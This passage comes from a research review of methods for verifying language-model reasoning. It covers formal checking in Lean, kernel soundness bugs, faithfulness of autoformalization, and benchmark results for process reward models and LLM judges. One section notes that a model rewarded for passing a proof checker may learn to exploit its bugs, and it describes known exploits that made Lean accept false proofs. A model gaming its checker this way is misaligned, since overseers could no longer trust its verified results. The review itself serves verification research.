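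Two translations can disagree because the original argument has a gap. For Chain B, the close translation might omit the condition that x is not zero, while the stricter one might add it. SymDiag could then report a translation error, although the condition is missing from the chain itself. Two translations can also agree and both be wrong, since the same model writes them.

SymDiag reached an F1 of 70.7 for telling sound chains from flawed ones on 240 chains that people had checked, the highest of the methods compared. Three rounds of auditing reduced translation errors from 20.1% of cases to almost none. But Cui and colleagues describe these errors as failures of Prolog syntax, so the improvement shows that nearly all the programs could run, but not that they meant the same as the original steps.

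### VeryTrace: a language for partly formal reasoning

*VeryTrace* leaves some steps in ordinary language and makes only the rest executable. A model translates the chain into a purpose-built language with four kinds of step:

- COMPUTE contains a calculation, which a program runs again.
- ASSUME introduces a premise, which an LLM judge compares with the problem.
- DEDUCE draws an inference by a named rule, such as "if A implies B and A is true, then B is true". An LLM judge decides whether the inference is correct.
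- CONCLUDE gives the answer, and an LLM judge decides whether it follows from the earlier steps.

A program also checks that no step relies on a later one, and it tests any constraint written as code, such as a rule that a robot must never enter a certain square. One model extracts the facts and constraints from the question before another sees the chain. If the first model saw the chain too, it might leave out a constraint that the chain had violated.

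A pass from VeryTrace therefore means different things for different steps. In Chain C, a program would confirm the sum in C3, but an LLM judge would have to notice that the age is wrong. An LLM judge would also have to decide whether dividing by x in Chain B was a valid deduction.

The researchers tested VeryTrace by letting a model repair its chain up to five times. With a Qwen model trained for reasoning, success at planning a robot's route rose from 60.3% to 89.3%. On the 2025 AIME, accuracy rose from 83.3% to 90.0%, or two more problems out of 30. On questions about family relationships, it rose from 36.0% to 70.0%, but a method in which the model asks and answers its own checking questions reached 70.3%. The formal language probably helped most with planning because a program can test a robot's position after every move, whereas the LLM judge has to do more of the checking on family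 relationships.

### Where formal checking runs out

Mathlib has more than 56,000 entries in algebra, but only about 5,800 in geometry, 6,500 in number theory and 7,500 in combinatorics. Ospanov and colleagues examined 50 MATH steps that HERMES had proved and 50 that it had neither proved nor refuted. Only one of the proved steps was about geometry, compared with 16 of the other 50. Pseudo-Formalization doesn't need such a library, but it relies on a language model instead of a proof assistant's kernel to do the checking.

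Checking a finished proof takes little computation. In a pilot by Bao and colleagues with eight very short chains, Lean took about 0.36 seconds per chain on an ordinary processor. Writing the statement and searching for a proof take much more. Safe made about seven proof attempts per step on average, and Liu and colleagues estimate that it needs four to eight times as many model queries as a PRM. They suggest that with a weaker model such as Llama 3.0, it may be better to use that computation to generate more solutions and score them with a less computationally demanding method.

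Other steps are hard to translate because their terms have no exact meaning. Whether a delay in delivering goods was "reasonable" may decide a court case, but no library defines the word. A model could invent a definition, such as "less than 30 days", but the solver would then be checking what follows from the invented definition. The model can instead leave "reasonable" undefined and treat "the delay was reasonable" as a premise. The solver can then check whether the rest of the argument follows, while a person decides whether to accept the premise.

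## What a formal pass does and does not establish

Lean can accept a proof even though the chain behind it is wrong. Both of these theorems pass:

```lean
theorem chain_A : (16 : ℚ) / 64 = 1 / 4 := by norm_num

theorem chain_B (x : ℝ) (h : x = 3) : x ^ 2 = 3 * x := by
  rw [h]; norm_num
```

The tactic `norm_num` does the arithmetic. The equation in `chain_A` is true, but Chain A reached it by cancelling the sixes, a step the Lean proof doesn't contain. The theorem `chain_B` confirms that 3 solves x² = 3x, but Chain B depends on the converse, that any solution must be 3. The converse is false because x = 0 is also a solution.

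Anyone who relies on a formal pass therefore has four questions to settle:

1. Is the kernel sound, so that it never accepts a false proof?
2. Does the proof use extra axioms or leave gaps?
3. Does the formal statement say what the author meant?
4. Does the formal proof follow the original argument?

Chain B's formal statement is too weak, and Chain A's formal proof takes a different route from the chain's own reasoning. Programs can do most of the checking of the kernel and the axioms. Checking the statement and the argument requires a person or a language model, because it involves comparing formal text with ordinary language.

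### Errors in the kernel

A kernel could accept a false proof because its logic is inconsistent or because the program has a bug. Bugs are the more practical worry, since logicians have studied the logic closely. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) builds on the known result that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when standard set theory is consistent with the added assumption that there are infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", a kind of very large infinite number.

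On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers n by 3n + 1 always leads to 1. The proof had no visible gaps and Lean accepted it, but it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel. Lean's creator explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026). Users can define data types that refer to other data types. If such a reference had a parameter that the definition never used, the kernel dropped the parameter without checking it. An ill-formed expression in that position could make the kernel accept a proof of "False", from which every statement follows. The developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving a report with a minimal example.

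The false proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust. That version had an unrelated bug, and the proof exploited both it and the bug in Lean's kernel. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works, provided that users keep both programs up to date. Paulson (2026) wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel let through, but the postmortem, published two days later, reports some. An AI system specialised in cybersecurity had helped find further bugs in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. However, release notes in The Lean Language Reference describe another kernel bug that allowed a false proof, which nanoda also accepted, so a second checker reduces the risk but does not remove it.

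*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Lean has shipped with four additional kernels since October 2026. Claude models, under close human supervision, wrote one of them, con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent if the set theory behind it is. The proof rules out mistakes in the checking algorithm, but not in the compiler that turns it into a running program. Another kernel, con-ron, therefore implements the same algorithm in Rust, where the same compiler bug is unlikely. There is some circularity because the official kernel checked the consistency proof, but a false proof could only have passed by exploiting a bug in that kernel.

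### Extra axioms and missing proofs

A sound kernel still accepts whatever follows from the axioms it receives, and Lean lets users add their own. Someone who wanted Chain B to pass could write:

```lean
axiom cancel (a b c : ℝ) : a * b = c * b → a = c
```

This lets one cancel a common factor even when it is zero. Lean can then prove x = 3 from x · x = 3 · x, but it can also prove 1 = 2 from 1 · 0 = 2 · 0.

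Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including those its lemmas use. Ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones. If the list includes `sorryAx`, someone has left a proof incomplete with `sorry`, perhaps in a lemma in another file. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists this and other checks in order of strictness.

| Check | What it adds | What one must still trust |
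|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor | The kernel accepted a proof of this theorem | The imported files, which may contain gaps or extra axioms |
| Listing the axioms | No gaps or extra axioms anywhere in the proof | That no code bypassed the kernel |
| Replaying the proof with lean4checker | The stored proofs pass the kernel in a fresh run | That nobody built the stored files to deceive |
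| The program comparator | An isolated build, and a comparison with a trusted copy of the statement | The logic, the kernel, the isolation and the trusted copy |

The current version of the manual classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious and recommends checking them with comparator. This precaution is reasonable because a model that a developer rewards for passing the checker may learn to exploit its bugs. The security company Trail of Bits used a bug in a function that cuts up strings to make Lean 4.33.1 show check marks next to a nonsensical proof (*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). The kernel was not at fault in that case, but according to the release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026), the Collatz bug worked even against comparator.

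### Statements that say something else

No number of kernels helps if the statement is wrong. A post on the blog of the Xena Project, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), gives a Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ if a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Nobody will be able to prove it, so the mistake should come to light. A misstatement that is true does more harm. Take the theorem that every continuous function f on the interval from 0 to 1 has a maximum:

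there is a point c such that, for every x, f(x) ≤ f(c).

Swapping the order of "there is" and "for every" gives

for every x, there is a point c such that f(x) ≤ f(c).

This holds for any function, since one can choose c = x. Lean would accept a one-line proof of it, which a careless reader might mistake for a proof of the theorem.

Even finding out which statement was checked can take work. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by AI. Around 45% came with Lean code, according to a Xena Project post, although the post later gives a count of 290 such theorems, which would be 40%. In about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader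 who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed it did. Three papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error, but three is too few to measure how much the Lean code helps.

Some statements also rest on definitions that nobody has reviewed. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions. According to the post, the best evidence for these definitions is that the theorem is provable. Provability is good evidence against mistakes that would make the theorem false, as in the Fermat example, but not against mistakes that make it easier to prove.

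### How often translations go wrong

In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had eight systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean, without proofs. They counted a translation as accepted if it compiled and two LLM judges, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

The best system was an agent built on GPT-5.2 that could search Lean's library and read the compiler's messages. It produced 198 statements that compiled (87.2%), but the judges accepted only 131 (57.7%). The compiler's messages accounted for most of the improvement in compilation over an agent without tools. But an agent can remove an error by changing the statement's meaning, and nearly half of that improvement came from statements the judges rejected.

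The researchers checked the criterion against people in three ways.

| What people reviewed | What they found |
|---|---|
| 70 of the agent's accepted translations | One expert considered 67 faithful |
| All 67 of its translations that compiled but were rejected | A majority of three reviewers confirmed 54 errors and considered 13 faithful |
| 59 translations by another system, Aristotle | The criterion agreed with the majority of three reviewers on 54 |

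The criterion therefore rarely passes a bad translation but rejects some good ones. Applying the first two results to all the agent's output suggests that about 138 of the 227 translations (61%) were faithful. Pairs of reviewers gave the same verdict in only 76% to 91% of cases, so the criterion's 91.5% agreement with the majority is about as high as one could expect.

These results don't carry over to better translators. When GPT-5.2 judged single attempts by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it accepted 83% of each model's translations, compared with 21% of its own single attempts. A further review of the 54 translations it rejected found only four real errors. Claude Opus 5.5 took part in that review, so the review may be biased in favour of its translations. Even so, a higher share of mistaken rejections is expected when errors are rarer.

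### Checking a translation

One common remedy is to translate the formal statement back into ordinary language and compare it with the original, as HERMES does. This comparison can miss the details that make the formal statement wrong. For example, a literal translation of the faulty Fermat statement begins "for all natural numbers a, b and c", which looks right to a reader who doesn't count 0 as a natural number.

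Across all the systems that Zhang and colleagues tested, GPT-5.2 accepted 1,326 translations, and Gemini, a second judge from another company's model family, accepted all but 17 of them. This agreement could mean that GPT-5.2 was nearly always right or, as the researchers warn, that the two models make the same mistakes.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) tests a translation by checking what follows from it. A language model writes "probes", which are statements that should or should not follow from the original, and Lean tries to derive each one from the translation. To find good probes, the method introduces an error into the original, for example by dropping a condition or swapping "there is" and "for every", and asks for probes that distinguish the two versions. For the theorem about maxima, one such probe is that f has an upper bound. This follows immediately from the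 correct version, but the swapped version gives no reason to believe it.

The researchers estimate that a single probe exposes the hardest kind of error to detect 31% of the time, so 13 independent probes would all miss it less than 1% of the time. On a test set of 2,183 pairs of statements, the method caught 89.6% of unfaithful translations, compared with 63.3% for an LLM judge. The method wrongly flagged 3.0% of faithful translations.

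However, the method has a logical weakness. It treats two statements as equivalent if Lean can prove each from the other, and any two proved theorems meet that condition. Lean's library already contains the fact that a continuous function on this interval has an upper bound, so Lean can prove the probe from the swapped version without using that version. The method can therefore separate two true statements only when its prover fails to prove the probe independently within the 30 seconds allowed. Zhang and colleagues use a similar equivalence test for a different purpose, and they avoid the problem by also checking that each proof uses the statement it starts from.

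Finding where a translation went wrong is harder still. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao et al., 2026) tested eight models on matching the phrases of a statement to the parts of its Lean version and marking the mismatches. The best, GPT-6 Astra, found every defect in only 34.3% of the faulty translations. When the researchers withheld the surrounding text, which made some statements ambiguous, the best model recognised only 28.2% of the ambiguous cases. Human experts also miss defects. One of the textbook statements covered vector spaces over the real or the complex numbers, but an expert-made benchmark translated it for the complex numbers only, and other experts later corrected it.

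### Using Lean as evidence about one step

*FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) uses Lean to find the first error in a written proof, but counts a Lean result only if the translation into Lean passes a faithfulness check. It also guards against a prover that skips the faulty step. If a proof goes from a to b and then from b to c, a strong prover might show directly that a implies c without testing either step. FaithSieve therefore splits the proof into small transitions, each with the assumptions and the goal at that point. A language model rates how suspicious each transition looks, and the system examines the earliest suspicious one and a few before it.

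A language model then compares each Lean statement with the original claim and gives it the score

S = √(S_prem × S_conc) × S_hol.

Here S_prem is the average score for how well the statement keeps the original premises, S_conc is the same for the conclusion, and S_hol is a rating of the whole statement that covers errors such as reversed implications. If a translation drops one of four premises and is otherwise perfect, S_prem is 0.75 and S is 0.87. But if the translation of Chain B added the premise "x ≠ 0", it would still keep everything in the original, so S_prem could remain at 1 and only S_hol could reflect the addition.

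Using GPT-5.4, FaithSieve correctly identified the first wrong step, or the absence of one, in 81.4% of 350 olympiad-style proofs, compared with 72.3% when the same model judged the proofs directly. On 200 university-level proofs, the figures were 84.5% and 75.0%. These gains are useful, but the comparison doesn't show how much came from Lean and how much from splitting the proof and checking it piece by piece, which also helped in methods that use no formal tools.

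### Whether the proof follows the argument

A formal pass shows that a theorem is true if the formal statement is faithful to it. It shows that a particular reasoning chain is sound only if the formal proof also follows that chain. Lean doesn't check this, since its kernel treats any two proofs of the same statement as interchangeable.

*Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (Mao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a proposition from Euclid's *Elements*: if two angles of a triangle are equal, the sides opposite them are also equal. Euclid supposes that one side is longer, cuts off a piece equal to the shorter side and shows that a smaller triangle would then equal the whole one, which is absurd. Lean also accepts a proof of a few lines that compares the triangle with its mirror image and uses none of Euclid's steps.

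Their system, Pistis, instead gives each sentence of Euclid's proof its own formal step. They set five conditions for a faithful proof:

- The sentences, taken in order, cover the whole original proof.
- Each sentence makes a single claim.
- Each formal claim and assumption says the same as its sentence.
- The formal claims come in the same order as the sentences.
- Every result that a sentence cites appears before the claim it supports.

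A program checks the first condition and the last two, but human experts have to check the others. The conditions are not sufficient, and perfect faithfulness is impossible, because a formal proof has to supply what the author left out. In the triangle proof, for example, Euclid writes "Let AB be greater" and doesn't explain why the other case is the same.

The method found at least 52 gaps in the first three books of the *Elements*, including two places where the translated text cites the wrong proposition. A faithful translation of Chain A would have to state the rule for cancelling digits, which Lean could then refute.

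Most models that translate proofs into Lean would probably not preserve an error in the original. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Gui, Yang and Shi, 2026) made 2,637 small changes to problems and proofs that were correct, and many of the changes introduced an error. In one example, a proof goes from 2x + 3 = 17 to 2x = 14, and the altered version replaces 2x = 14 with 2x = 16. A faithful translation would contain 2x = 16, and Lean would reject it. The seven models in the study mostly failed to carry over changes to the proof, and often restored the original, here 2x = 14. Other changes deleted the reason for a step but kept its result, to test whether the models would leave the gap or fill it.

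Four of the seven models are theorem provers, which are rewarded in training for finding a proof that works, so it is not surprising that they repair what they read. But the two models built to translate proofs also had limited robustness. A verifier that uses a model that repairs proofs would pass a flawed one, because Lean would check the repaired version. LLM judges make the same mistake when they silently repair an argument. Paraphrasing a correct proof also changed how often the models translated it correctly, though it should make no difference.

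### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on one line, apart from some "trivial" ones. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no comments.

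Formal proofs have quickly grown too long for anyone to read. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) recalls that the 500,000-line formal proof of the Kepler conjecture took people about 20 work-years, whereas Anthropic's models wrote 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the statement and the proof were correct. The table shows how each of the four questions was settled.

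| Question | What programs checked | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Is the kernel sound? | Several kernels accepted the proof, including con-leche and con-ron | Wrote or supervised the kernels |
| Are there extra axioms or gaps? | The theorem uses only the three standard axioms, and a search found no "sorry" | Chose which axioms to allow |
| Is the statement right? | Two programs confirmed that the theorem is exactly the version in Lean's library | Experts in Lean and number theory read that version and its definitions |
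| Does the proof follow the original argument? | Nothing | Nothing, as there is no published argument to compare |

People had little to read because Lean's library already defined the zeta function and stated the Riemann hypothesis. The Xena Project reports that just stating the Hodge conjecture currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of the library. Even if a proof of it passed every kernel, experts could need months to read those lines before they knew what the proof established.

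The Lean proof establishes that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but Maier points out that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the proof from beginning to end. Alpöge chose not to publish a draft in ordinary prose, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. He expects the argument can be greatly simplified and plans to write it up. Readers will have to check the reasoning in that version separately, because the Lean proof guarantees only the conclusion.

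## How verifiers are tested, and what the scores show

A benchmark for verifiers is a collection of reasoning chains with labeled faults. Its developers run a verifier on the chains and count how often the verifier's verdicts match the labels.

The errors may be natural or planted. Natural errors are ones that a model made while solving a problem. They resemble the errors a verifier will encounter in use, but an expert has to find them. Developers plant errors by editing correct chains, for example by deleting the line that considers x = 0 from a solution of x² = 3x. They then know the location and type of each error, and can use a language model to produce thousands more. But models may rarely make such errors themselves, and sometimes the edit doesn't create an error.

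### ProcessBench: finding the first error

For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected natural errors by having 12 Qwen and Llama models solve problems from four public test sets. They chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers. Because some models wrote many short paragraphs and others a few long ones, they used another model to divide all the solutions into steps again. The benchmark has 3,400 solutions.

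Annotators with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics marked the first step that contained a false calculation, a bad inference, a misunderstanding or a missing condition. They ignored later steps, because people disagree about whether a step such as C3, which reasons correctly from a false premise, is wrong. Many annotators hesitated when unsure how to solve a problem, so the researchers gave them reference solutions. Three annotators checked each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. The researchers discarded a solution if no three annotators agreed.

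| Source of problems | Right-answer solutions with a flawed step | First three annotators agreed, flawed solutions | First three annotators agreed, sound solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH (competitions) | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad level) | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

On the hardest problems, 51.8% of the solutions with right answers contained an error. These solutions came from open models from 2024, and stronger models may well make fewer such errors. But the rate rose with difficulty for every model in the study.

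The score for each set of problems is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b),

where a is the share of flawed solutions in which the verifier names the first faulty step, and b is the share of sound solutions in which it reports no error. Suppose a verifier names the right step in 50 of 100 flawed solutions and accepts 90 of 100 sound ones. The plain average is 70%, but F1 is 64%. A verifier that accepts everything has an average of 50% and an F1 of 0. On Chain B, a verifier that blames B2 instead of B1 gets no credit, although it was right to reject the chain.

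In the original tests, Math-Shepherd's PRM averaged 31.5, and the best PRM already released by other groups averaged 42.1. A PRM the researchers trained on PRM800K's human labels reached 56.5. Prompted judges did better, with GPT-4o scoring 61.9 and o1-mini 87.9. The PRMs' scores also dropped more on hard problems. Skywork's 7-billion-parameter model fell from 70.8 on GSM8K to 21.0 on Omni-MATH, while o1-mini fell only from 93.2 to 82.4.

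Two studies from 2026 report verifiers that score well above the early PRMs but below o1-mini's 87.9. TIPS, which Fan and colleagues trained on outcome labels, reached 85.2, and GPT-5.4-Instruct reached 79.4 in the same study. The largest version of GPRM, a PRM from Zhang and colleagues that reads the whole chain before judging a step, scored 75.8 in November 2026. All the general models in the GPRM comparison date from 2024, so these studies don't show what the strongest current models would score. The o1-mini score is best read as an old result that few people have tried to beat with a newer judge.

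The results are mixed on whether verifiers need step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) reports a very low F1 for a PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels, and concludes that step annotations remain particularly important for ProcessBench. TIPS is a counterexample, at least among verifiers that write a critique.

### PRMBench: nine kinds of test case

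In *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) planted errors in correct solutions from PRM800K to find out which kinds verifiers miss. They had GPT-4o rewrite the solutions to include one of eight kinds of fault. For a ninth category, a reasoning model supplied different correct solutions to the same problem. Volunteers checked a tenth of the 6,216 cases and found the change correct in over 92% of those they checked.

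The score combines F1 for sound steps with F1 for flawed ones. Only about one step in six is flawed, so a verifier that accepts every step would score about 46 if the two F1 scores counted equally. Math-Shepherd's PRM scored 47.0. The table compares one of the best PRMs from the original study with GPRM and people.

| What the chain contains | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | GPRM-14B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
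| A redundant step | 50.4 | 69.5 | 80.2 |
| Circular reasoning | 58.8 | 64.8 | 81.7 |
| A claim that contradicts known facts | 73.7 | 80.3 | 84.8 |
| Steps that contradict each other | 71.1 | 76.1 | 85.0 |
| A rule that holds only in another domain | 72.2 | 75.4 | 81.3 |
| A false claim stated with confidence | 78.6 | 82.6 | 86.1 |
| A missing condition or premise | 60.3 | 65.9 | 81.6 |
| A subtly altered statement | 71.2 | 75.2 | 82.1 |
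| A different correct solution | 99.4 | 99.5 | 96.2 |
| Overall | 68.2 | 74.6 | 83.8 |

Missing conditions, the fault in Chain B, are among the hardest faults for both models to detect. The low scores for redundant steps are less worrying. A redundant step can be valid, so a PRM trained to recognise validity should accept it, but PRMBench counts accepting it as a mistake. The near-perfect scores in the ninth category can also mislead, because a verifier that accepts everything does well there. One PRM scored 99.8 in that category but recognised only 13.0% of flawed steps across the benchmark.

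General models prompted as judges scored slightly higher than PRMs in the original study. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o1-mini both scored 68.8, though o1-mini judged only 394 of the cases. GPRM has since scored higher than both, but people still score nine points higher than GPRM.

### DeltaBench: long chains

The chains in ProcessBench and PRMBench are short compared with those of reasoning models, which try several approaches and correct themselves. He, Li and colleagues (2025) built DeltaBench from 1,236 such chains by three reasoning models, in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* The chains average 4,418 tokens and cover programming, science and general reasoning as well as mathematics. GPT-4 grouped the steps of each chain into sections, 16 on average, each dealing with one subtask. Graduates in the relevant subjects then marked every section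 that contained an error.

On DeltaBench, the verifier has to find all the faulty sections, and no model scored well. GPT-4-turbo had the highest F1 score, 40.8. The best PRM, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, scored 29.2, ahead of the 72-billion-parameter version. Surprisingly, o1-mini scored only 19.9, though it led ProcessBench. Length may be part of the reason, since judges got worse as chains grew longer. But DeltaBench also covers other subjects, uses larger units and has a harder task than ProcessBench, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length.

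PRMs were steadier on long chains, presumably because they score one section after another. Their F1 scores may also understate how useful they are for directing a person's attention. In 49% of the chains, the section that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored lowest contained an error. Most verifiers were best at spotting wrong calculations and worst at spotting a bad choice of strategy.

### Hard2Verify: proofs by frontier models

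Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) built *Hard2Verify* to test verifiers on harder problems and subtler mistakes. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 attempt 80 olympiad-level problems from 2024 or later, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. They kept 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in total. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling them, including three rounds of review.

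Under the strict labeling standard, a step is wrong if it uses an earlier mistake, as C3 does, or if it cites a result without justifying its use. By this standard, 42% of the steps were wrong, and only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct.

The benchmark tests verifiers on three tasks: judging every step, judging the whole solution and finding the first error. It scores all three with the same formula as ProcessBench, with the two accuracies in the formula defined to suit each task.

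| Verifier | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | 60.3 | 41.5 | 26.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

The weaker judges accepted nearly every step. In one solution, Gemini proved a claim for a single input and then treated it as true in general, and a fairly strong open model approved the step without mentioning the gap. Pandit and colleagues say the PRMs were worse than random guessing at finding the first error, but they assume guessing would score 50, which is too high because a solution has about nine steps to choose from.

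GPT-OSS-120B's score for judging every step rose from 61.5 at low reasoning effort to 74.6 at high effort. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort runs of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B hardly improved its score. The effect of changing the prompt varied by model. When Gemini labelled every step and the researchers took the first one it marked wrong, its score for finding the first error rose from 52.5 to 62.8, but the same change lowered another model's score from 45.2 to 33.6.

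Pandit and colleagues also report that verifying is easier than solving, because models judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had written correctly. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that approved all its own steps without checking them would agree with the experts on exactly the steps it had written correctly, making the two shares equal. If it caught just a few errors and rejected no correct steps, its share for verifying would be higher.

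### Why the rankings disagree

The next table gives scores for different kinds of verifiers. The benchmarks use different formulas, so only the order within a column is meaningful. For Hard2Verify, the table shows the score for finding the first error.

| Verifier | Kind | ProcessBench | PRMBench | DeltaBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Judge | – | – | – | 69.7 |
| o1-mini | Judge | 87.9 | 68.8 | 19.9 | – |
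| DeepSeek-R1 | Judge | – | 67.8 | 28.4 | 45.4 |
| GPT-4o | Judge | 61.9 | 66.8 | 30.9 | – |
| TIPS (4B) | Generative verifier | 85.2 | – | – | – |
| GPRM-14B | Generative verifier | 75.8 | 74.6 | – | – |
| GenPRM-7B | Generative verifier | 74.3 | 67.4 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Score-only PRM | 78.3 | 68.2 | 26.4 | 37.3 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Score-only PRM | 42.1 | 65.1 | 2.2 | 8.4 |

The best judges usually beat the best score-only PRMs, and generative verifiers do well for their size on the two benchmarks where they have scores. Other rankings change with the benchmark and the task. GPT-4o is 26 points behind o1-mini on ProcessBench but 11 points ahead on DeltaBench. GPRM is behind the large Qwen PRM on ProcessBench but ahead of it on PRMBench. On the same proofs with the same labels, UniversalPRM is better than the Qwen PRM at judging every step but worse at finding the first error.

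Rankings change even more when the task is to choose the best of several solutions. Suppose a PRM scores sound steps 0.9 and flawed steps 0.7, and steps above 0.5 are accepted. It accepts every flawed step, so it scores zero on ProcessBench. But it selects very well, because it always ranks a sound solution above a flawed one. Selection tests also usually grade only the final answers.

Lee and Hockenmaier compared published ProcessBench scores with results for best-of-N selection and found that verifiers that did well on one tended to do well on the other. The R² was 0.69, meaning that a straight line through the data accounts for 69% of the variation in one score. Song and colleagues found no such tendency between PRMBench scores and selection accuracy when seven PRMs each chose among eight solutions. Somers' D, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other,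 was −0.05. Math-Shepherd's PRM had the lowest PRMBench score of the seven but the second-best selection accuracy.

I don't think the −0.05 proves that the two skills are unrelated, because selection accuracy ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1%, and small chance differences could easily reorder the models. Song and colleagues also multiplied the step scores for every PRM, which suits PRMs trained on some kinds of labels better than others. Still, a developer can't safely choose a PRM for one task by its score on the other. Similarly, Rahman and colleagues found that the version of their verifier that gave only verdicts scored higher on ProcessBench (67.5 against 65.7), but the version that explained its verdicts provided better rewards for training a model.

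Scores for validity and coherence are correlated. Lee and Hockenmaier compared them using two PRMBench categories, contradictions between steps for validity and missing premises for coherence. But GPT-4o inserted both kinds of error into solutions from the same source, so the correlation might be weaker for natural errors.

### Uncertain labels, leaks and old mistakes

A verifier can lose points for a correct judgment if the benchmark's label is wrong. The first three ProcessBench annotators agreed on fewer than half of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. Some disagreement is to be expected, since they had to agree on where the error was and not just on whether there was one. Discarding the unresolved cases makes the remaining labels more reliable, but probably also removes many of the hardest solutions. Strong judges may also find errors that people overlooked, as GPT-5 did in proofs that Huang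 and colleagues' graders had passed. When scores are near the top of a benchmark, someone therefore has to read the cases where the verifier and the label disagree to know whether a higher score means a better verifier.

Contamination is another problem. ProcessBench takes its problems from public test sets, so a judge may remember the answer and reject a solution because it ends differently. Hard2Verify reduces this risk by using recent problems, most of which have no short answer, though official solutions to olympiad problems are also public. PRMBench overlaps more directly with training data because its solutions come from PRM800K. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) therefore leaves out every model trained on PRM800K when it reports PRMBench scores. That rule would exclude GPRM, but GPRM's 4-billion-parameter version scored 72.9 before the training stage that used PRM800K and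 73.9 afterwards, so direct training on that data explains little of its lead.

Benchmarks also become outdated as the models that write the solutions improve. The Qwen PRM's score for finding the first error fell from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on Hard2Verify, and Llama 3.3's fell from 58.0 to 2.5. Harder problems and stricter labels explain some of the drop. But Hard2Verify allows a fairer comparison, because three models solved problems from the same pool. All three verifiers that Pandit and colleagues examined in detail caught the mistakes of Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest solver, more often than those of the other two solvers. A score on old chains is therefore likely to overstate how well a verifier will check a newer model, and Hard2Verify's own solutions are now more than a year old.

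### Beyond competition mathematics

Three of these four benchmarks are mainly or entirely mathematics, as is almost half of DeltaBench. In DeltaBench's mathematical chains, faulty reasoning was the most common error. In its physics, chemistry and biology chains, misunderstandings were the most common, and false or misapplied knowledge was as common as faulty reasoning. A test that uses only mathematics will therefore contain few errors like C2, the false claim about Einstein's age.

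Two benchmarks from 2025 are called VerifyBench. *VerifyBench* (2025) compares specialised verifiers with general models on about 1,000 questions each from mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. It includes correct answers with unusual wording, which a strict verifier may reject, and subtle errors that a lenient one may accept. The other *VerifyBench* (2025) tests verifiers that have a reference answer to compare with, and finds that small models in particular still struggle even with this help.

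Zheng and colleagues' survey of PRMs lists further tests for reasoning about images and for agents that click and type on web pages. REVEAL covers factual questions. But Lee and Hockenmaier point out that law, medicine, finance and large software projects need expert reasoning as well as agreement with documents, and few benchmarks test both.

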